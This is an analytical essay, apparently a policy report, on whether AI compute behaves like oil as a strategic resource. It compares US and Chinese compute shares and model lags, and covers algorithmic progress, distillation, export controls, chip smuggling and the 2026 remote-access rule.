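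In November METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. The forecasters all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

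The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues warned that their quickly published work might contain modelling errors. But earlier sceptics have become more sympathetic. After studying the group's models in 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch expected superhuman coding to take longer. A year later, one of its forecasters wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close to our reality".

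Cotra's dates now look much too late. She was roughly right about spending, but methods have improved considerably faster than she assumed. Davidson's three-year forecast can't be judged yet, because nobody has established when AI could first do 20 percent of cognitive tasks. However, the speed-up that METR reports is the mechanism he described. Aschenbrenner's date for automated AI research can't be judged yet either. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) notes that the US government had not launched the formal AI project he expected by 2027 or 2028.

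### National shares of compute

American companies and sites hold most of the world's AI compute on every measure, but China's share depends on what one counts.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI clusters by location, 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute owned by companies, end of 2025 | over 70% for the five largest owners alone | just over 5% |

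The first row is Carnegie's figure. The second is from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which reports an October 2026 estimate that uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The third leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

Smuggling explains much of the difference between the last two rows. Five percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is about 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by the end of 2025, which raises China's share to about 8 percent. The true number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

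China's own production won't change these shares soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese producer, will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. *AI 2027* predicted that China would hold about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, which was close to the actual share.

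### How far behind are Chinese models?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, measures the gap between American and Chinese models as a length of time. It scores many models on the same tasks. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. CAISI then finds the earliest American model with about the same score as a given Chinese model and compares the dates.

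CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, and one from February in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute got similar results, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

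| Measured by | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all capabilities | Best at each date since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, all capabilities | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, all capabilities | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |

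Other measures suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the top American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), claimed more than that result showed. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best American models managed about 20 times.

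Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, but models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. According to CAISI, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and the American model Mythos Preview 92.9 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that the best models have nearly mastered. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Mythos Preview 80.1 percent. The number of months Chinese models lag behind American ones seems the better measure, although it compares only publicly released models.

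A lag measured in months also shrinks when the leaders speed up. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. At that rate, a model 8 points behind is seven months behind. If the frontier rose by 24 points a year, the same model would be four months behind. Epoch AI has measured a gap of 8 points, or four months, between the best freely downloadable models and the best closed ones since January 2026. Some of the apparent catching up in 2026 may therefore be due to faster progress at the frontier.

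Even so, the gap is much smaller than compute alone would suggest. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If capability depended only on compute, and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would reach today's American level after:

ln 7.2 / ln 2.5 = 2.2 years

At the faster growth rate of training runs, 4.4-fold a year, it would take 1.3 years, but the measured gap is about half a year. Chinese developers can concentrate their chips on a few models, and they learn from American methods and from the outputs of American models.

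In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present gap does not show how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down, because part of Chinese models' capability comes from the United States. Recent delays support this argument. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next large model, partly because American companies have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers, and that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

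### Has compute tracked capability, and has capability become power?

Compute and AI capability have grown steadily together, which supports the first half of the compute-centric argument. The country with the most compute has had the best models since at least 2023, and developers who run short of chips report delays. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, researchers varied the amount of compute directly, so compute is likely part of the cause of the growth in capability.

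Compute is not the only cause of AI progress. In September 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's index then began rising by 14 points a year, while models without this method improved by only 6. Growth in chip sales had slowed since its 2023 surge, so the faster progress came from a new way of using compute and not simply from having more. Spending on researchers and data has risen along with compute, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

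The second half, that a compute lead becomes lasting national power, has hardly been tested. The Carnegie paper gives no date or measure for grading it. The few relevant events don't favour it. In 2025 the United States had several times as much compute as China, yet it relaxed some chip controls and cut tariffs after China restricted rare earths. This counts only a little against Aschenbrenner, whose forecast concerns a superintelligence that nobody has built.

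His forecast depends on whether a lead reinforces itself, which is Ding and Dafoe's cumulative logic. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and AI begins to speed up its research 1.7-fold while its rival's pace stays the same. After a year the leader has made progress that would previously have taken 20.4 months and the rival has made 12 months' worth, so the lead has grown to about 15 months. If the rival can copy the results or use similar AI in its own research, the lead grows more slowly or not at all. From 2023 to mid-2026 Chinese models stayed between 4 and 14 months behind and finished near the low end of that range, although Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute fell. But most of that period came before AI had begun to speed up AI research noticeably, so it is weak evidence of what a lead will be worth once it does.

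## Does compute behave like the earlier resources?

Whether a lead in AI lasts depends partly on how well a rival can manage with fewer chips. Suppliers of oil, rubber and rare earths had leverage only while buyers could not find other sources, use less or switch to substitutes, and the same test applies to compute.

### The case for comparing compute with oil

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that compute is like oil because it is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce. As evidence of its value, IAPS cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. It also notes that, for over a decade, AI models trained with more compute have scored better on tests.

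The evidence is strongest for concentration. No oil producer has ever had a position comparable to those of the leading firms in the chip supply chain. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

The evidence that compute is scarce is weaker. IAPS points out that Nvidia's flagship chip costs three times as much as the flagship of five years earlier, after inflation. But the newer chip does several times as many calculations a second, so each calculation has become cheaper. In the 1973 oil shock, by contrast, buyers paid four times as much for the same barrel of oil.

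IAPS cites the wartime oil shortages of Germany and Japan as evidence that compute can be controlled. The shortages show that cutting off oil can cripple an army, but the American embargo also prompted Japan to attack.

Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, compare chips with oil because the usual alternative, nuclear technology, fits worse. In both industries, private companies dominate, supply chains are vulnerable, and governments compete for access. They therefore recommend policies like those governments developed for oil, such as international regulatory bodies and rules for a stable domestic market. Their argument is about which policies to copy, so it would hold even if having the most chips did not make a country the strongest.

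### Chips age, and nobody can store their output

The table compares compute with oil and rare earths on the features that mattered most in earlier cases.

| Feature | Oil | Rare earths | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest chokepoint | Strait of Hormuz, about a fifth of world supply before the 2026 war | Chinese refineries, 85 percent in 2025 | ASML's most advanced machines, 100 percent |
| Time to add supply | Ten years for American output to double after 2008 | Nine years for a typical mine | Over four years for TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona |
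| Stockpiling | Works for months | Works, and is cheap | Chips keep, but newer ones soon outclass them |
| Efficiency gains | Use per dollar of world output has more than halved since 1973 | Japan uses about 30 percent less than in 2010 | Compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year |

Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, estimates that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years, because they run hot and new chips are much better. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, run models four to five times as fast as the previous generation, the H100. Companies, however, spread the cost of the chips over five or six years in their accounts. Kshirsagar's estimate seems too low, since customers were still renting Nvidia's A100 five years after its 2020 launch.

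Losing access to new chips weakens a country more slowly than running out of petrol stops an army, because chips last for years. The country can keep using the chips it has, but it falls behind as others add more. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and one country's stock stays fixed, its share falls to 40 percent of the starting level after one year and 16 percent after two.

A country that rents computing abroad, or pays to use a foreign model, is far more exposed to a cut-off. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a government can fill an oil reserve but can't stockpile a model's answers, so the harm would be immediate.

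Leicht also asks whether a country could become an "AI oil state" by selling compute to others. A major oil power of the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world output. Leicht thought in 2025 that, in the best case, planned data centres might give the United Arab Emirates 5 to 10 percent of the world's compute, while projects across the European Union would reach perhaps 2 percent. But the Emirates would have to keep buying foreign chips, whereas they own their oil. Their lasting advantage might be getting chips running quickly when Western countries have too few data centres for their chips.

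### How fast algorithmic progress is

Algorithmic progress means better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. Researchers express it as a yearly factor, so at a sixfold rate, a model that took 600 chips to train last year would take 100 today.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining results from 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that:

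capability score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share the same methods. On average k was 0.168. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of:

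e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6 a year

The estimate depends heavily on k. The first two Llama families give a factor of 4 or 5, the third gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, instead measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after some model has reached it. The median rate is 16-fold a year and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. Results for individual capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold, so these estimates may not be reliable. A critic suggested in the comments that two inefficiently trained models had driven the result. Without them, the median was still 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold.

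| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper by some of the same researchers as Ho and colleagues, initial training only, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI's expectation for catching up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which warns that all these estimates are based on limited data. Many developers don't publish how much compute they use, and some tune their models to the tests. "Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

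### What a country with one fifth of the compute could match

On IAPS's figures, China has about one fifth as much AI supercomputing capacity as the United States. Suppose a country has a fifth of the leader's compute and adds none. If the compute needed for today's best model falls sixfold a year, then relative to what it needs, the country has:

0.2 × 6 = 1.2 times as much after one year

0.2 × 6 × 6 = 7.2 times as much after two years

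It can match today's best model within a year. By then the leader will have a better model, so the table also gives the constant lag between them if both keep increasing their training compute 4.4-fold a year, the recent rate for the largest models. That lag, in years, is ln 5 / ln(4.4 × the rate of algorithmic progress).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute relative to what today's best model will need, after one year | After two years | Steady lag behind the leader |
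|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7 to 8 months |
| 6-fold | 1.2 | 7.2 | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 2 | 20 | 5 months |
| 20-fold | 4 | 80 | 4 months |

Epoch AI has measured an average gap of seven months between American and Chinese models since 2023. Growth in compute alone would imply that the fivefold gap in compute produces a lag of about a year, but including improvements in methods removes most of the difference between that estimate and the measured gap. A country with a fifth of the compute is only months behind mainly because compute and methods are both advancing so fast. The calculation assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best models and that new methods reach the follower at once, which makes the calculated lag too short.

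The follower may also gain less from each new method. An earlier study found that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from inventions that become more efficient as compute increases, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its efficiency advantage over the previous design grew from about 6-fold to 26-fold as compute increased 30-fold. At that rate, a method that cut the leader's compute needs by a factor of ten would cut them by a factor of about five for a developer with a fifth of the compute.

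The largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute to which the results were extrapolated, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But the effect suggests that some of what people call algorithmic progress comes from having more chips.

### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Investors concluded that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

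V3 was closer to the existing trend than it seemed. According to IAPS, it matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. That is a decline of about 3.6-fold a year, near the low end of the estimates above, and part of it came from better chips. The $5.6 million figure also excluded earlier research and failed experiments.

R1 is harder to explain this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although the figure for o1 is close to a guess. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek did good engineering, but it also knew from o1 that the approach worked, and it may have learned from the outputs of American models.

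Some people concluded that a chip shortage is an advantage because it forces engineers to be inventive. IAPS replies that if this were true, governments would be taxing imports of AI chips and companies would be selling theirs, but they are doing the opposite. IAPS also cites the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency increases total use, and the evidence so far supports it. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

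The Jevons effect explains why Nvidia recovered, but it is little help in judging how far behind a rival is. DeepSeek's methods were public, so American companies could use them too. The leader therefore stays ahead if the goal is to have the best model. If the goal is to reach a fixed level, such as the ability to break into a power grid, the leader's extra compute gives it only a temporary advantage. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single consumer chip would be enough to train dangerous AI and governments could no longer police it by tracking compute.

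### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model. Because the stronger model's owner pays for most of the compute, distillation is the closest thing AI has to a substitute for chips. Oil has no equivalent, since studying another country's petrol doesn't reduce the oil needed to make it.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes one example from a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

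In September 2026 a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distillation on an industrial scale. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and describes "transfer stations", middlemen who hide where requests come from. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the cost of the data.

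Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It states that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Those models came out in August and September 2025, so they can only have contributed to later versions.

China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Distillation is common and legal, but the dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

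The best public figures on the scale of distillation come from Anthropic, which says that four Chinese companies exchanged at least 44.8 million messages with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, attributes 28.8 million of these to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that caused the panic of 2025. DeepSeek's total is the smallest of the four, but Anthropic can see only the use of its own models, so DeepSeek may have used others more heavily.

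An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. SCSP notes that one can't tell from a narrowing gap what narrowed it. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can use distillation to make up for several-fold of that tenfold difference, but not all of it.

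One reason is that small models retain only part of what they are taught. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models and tested them on mathematics problems and on hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters, billions | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 | 83.9% | 33.8% |

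Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and active parameters are the ones it uses at each step. The mathematics scores held up much better than the science scores, so anyone judging distilled models by a few favourable tests would overrate them. Distillation also depends on access to a stronger model, which its owner can refuse to release. A rival can use distillation to stay close behind, but can't easily use it to get ahead.

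### Can researchers replace chips?

A country short of chips could also hire more researchers to find better methods, some of which take little compute to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 inventions used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found that half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. But most of a leading company's compute goes to experiments, partly because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Epoch AI adds that the transformer and the first reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

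In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how far the companies shifted towards compute. A larger shift implies a higher elasticity of substitution.

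Whitfill and Wu got two contradictory estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that researchers and chips replace each other easily. But the models were growing too, so a realistic experiment took more compute each year. When they counted how many experiments of near-frontier size a company could run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

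Neither number deserves much weight, because the data cover 27 company-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate because it fixes the number of experiments in advance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a more recent model but leaves the question open, noting that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck.

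### If the supply of chips halved

The production function that showed how cut-offs hurt and then fade can be applied to an AI company. If OpenAI spends ten times as much on compute as on salaries, compute makes up about 0.9 of the two costs combined. With an elasticity of 1, halving the supply of compute leaves:

0.5^0.9 = 0.54

Output falls by about 46 percent. By comparison, halving the supply of crude oil with the same elasticity lowers world output by 1.4 percent, because the world spends about 2 percent of its income on it (0.5^0.02 ≈ 0.986).

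The size of the elasticity matters much less for compute than for oil. If it were 0.1, losing half the oil would cost the world about 24 percent of its output, so people who argue about oil shocks are mostly arguing about substitution. An AI company loses nearly half its output whatever the elasticity, because almost everything it buys is compute. Elasticity determines only whether it could recover by hiring:

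| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Fall in output if compute halves | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | No number would be enough |
| 1 | 46% | About 500 times as many |
| 2.58 | 46% | About 10 times as many |

Better methods would help more. If algorithms became three to six times more efficient each year, a company that lost half its compute could train its old models again after five to eight months, though its rivals would have improved too.

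The 46 percent probably overstates the loss because OpenAI's compute also serves customers, many of whom don't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a Mozilla executive who thinks models costing as little as a fiftieth as much are good enough for many routine tasks. Olson similarly argued that people in wartime give up inessential uses of food first.

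More importantly, this calculation measures the effect on AI output, while the one for oil measures the effect on the whole economy. Companies are investing almost $1 trillion in data centres this year, which is less than 1 percent of world income. Halving that would reduce world income by well under 1 percent at an elasticity of 1. Compute is much more important to AI than oil is to the economy, but it is less important to the economy than oil is. The 46 percent figure is relevant to national power only to the extent that AI determines that power, which is what the compute-centric forecasters are trying to prove.

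### The bottleneck keeps moving

Chips have not always been the scarcest part of the supply. In 2023 TSMC could make enough processors for Nvidia but fell short on packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Its chairman said the shortage would last about a year and a half. TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in 2024 and aimed to do so again in 2025.

By late 2025 memory was scarce as well. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make in large quantities. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had already sold its output for 2026. As manufacturers moved production towards AI, ordinary memory became much more expensive, and in December Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers. Memory had looked like a commodity that anyone could buy after Japan lost its lead in the 1990s, but it is now one of the things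 holding back Huawei's AI chips.

Electricity was a constraint at the same time, mainly in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's problem was power and it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. Developers facing long waits for a grid connection have installed their own gas turbines, but large turbines have waiting lists of several years. Power and cooling account for only about a quarter of projected spending on AI infrastructure, according to a McKinsey estimate that Kshirsagar cites, but the chips can't generate revenue without them.

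These shifts don't all favour the same countries. Packaging is concentrated in Taiwan and the fastest memory in South Korea, so when they were the scarce parts, control stayed with the United States and its partners. Electricity is different, because China generates far more of it than the United States. But China needs chips to turn that electricity into AI, and for now it is short of them.

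## Have strategies built on control of compute worked?

China is short of AI chips partly because the United States has limited exports of them since October 2022. The Gulf states and Europe have tried to gain influence by owning compute. Lawmakers in Brussels and California use training compute to decide which models need safety rules.

### The first export controls, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred Nvidia and other American firms from selling their best AI chips to China, and restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips. Two Washington think tanks described different goals for the controls. The title of CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reflects the most ambitious forecast, that China would be unable to build advanced AI. CNAS (2023) described a more modest aim, to keep "as large a lead as possible".

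The ambitious forecast was wrong. The rule identified banned chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* judges that officials overrated this limit and underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. In September 2023 Huawei also released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories to 14 or 16 nanometres. (A smaller number means denser, better circuits.)

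The administration banned the H800 that October. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the new rules as a bet that American innovation would outpace China's efforts to replace American technology. Nvidia then designed a chip for China, the H20, with about 15 percent of the H100's rated processing power. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese customers legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly weakened versions, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip.

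In December 2024 the United States added 140 companies and other organisations to its blacklist and banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need (CSIS, *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*). Huawei had already stockpiled this memory.

### Reversals in 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with limits that depended on the buyer's country. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It had banned exports of the H20 chip to China in April, but lifted the ban in July. China then restricted imports of the H20 because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

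In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's rated processing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that these sales would help China develop better frontier models and would make the controls harder to enforce.

IFP, an American think tank that supports strict controls, estimated that the United States would get 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. If it approved the B30A, a more modern chip that Nvidia wanted to sell, the ratio would fall below 4. If all American companies could sell comparable chips, China might get slightly more than the United States. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China.

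These figures assume that China would buy everything on offer. But it turned away the H20, and by June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon, both Chinese firms, were set to dominate the country's AI server market, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

### Did scarcity speed up Chinese chips?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave Huawei a captive market and a reason to improve. They can cite *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). China's restrictions on rare earths had a similar effect, leading foreign companies to find ways to use less of them.

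Defenders look at total output, which gives a very different picture. The table uses estimates by Epoch AI.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips made in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei has nearly doubled its output in a year, but it still makes less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. The average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has more than six times the processing power of the average Huawei chip.

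CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* did well at forecasting Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's. It made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI's figure turned out to match, so even the highest public estimate was too low by half. With that assumption, the paper still forecast that Huawei would produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing too.

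The ban on memory seems to have done the most to limit Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and that another 430,000 use foreign memory stockpiled or smuggled earlier. That stockpile should run out this year. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory can supply only about 240,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to catch up considerably by 2028. It expects the main problem after that to be the chips themselves, because the controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories about a factor of two behind in transistor density.

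Scarcity probably sped up Chinese substitutes, but nobody can say by how much, because Huawei had been on an American blacklist since 2019 and Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. The substitutes are taking far longer to develop than American synthetic rubber did in the 1940s. The critics' forecast may yet come true in the 2030s. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its less advanced factories, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the first such AI chip until 2030.

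### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute. It uses two methods, adding up chips that went missing from legitimate sales and estimating the size of the black market inside China. Publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

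In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on a guess that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of it.

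Trade records also support this. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

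A control that leaks this much can still have some effect, because smuggled chips may cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. But it falls far short of cutting off access.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also found they could legally use chips they were not allowed to buy. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented Nvidia A100s through other firms soon after the first controls. CNAS listed cloud access as an unsolved problem in 2023. Two years later, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by the South Korean journalist 황 (2026) in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진*.

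Estimates of China's compute depend heavily on whether they count rented chips. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's compute, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent, including smuggled and rented chips. The estimate ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access. The bill had not become law by early December, but a rule from the department's export-control bureau, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

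Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also allows for the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800:

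12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 H100s

At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, roughly a fiftieth of what Grok 4 needed. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek V3 would have been well over the limit. Linked data centres count as one, so it is hard to spread a large training run across several sites. Someone could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, which is enough to run many models but not to train the largest.

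Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department thinks smuggling is more likely. American companies are exempt if they file reports, and so are systems that recommend products or posts. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

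The department forecasts that the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. It is too early to check this, because existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. *The chip war's next battleground* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a slump in Chinese AI shares, which suggests that investors believe the forecast. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister, quoted in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), expects the tighter controls to reduce demand for data centres across South-East Asia. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (*China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, EconoTimes, 2026).

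After four years, the modest forecast has held up much better than the ambitious one. The United States kept a large lead in compute, but Chinese models stayed only about half a year behind. Nobody knows how far behind they would be without the controls.

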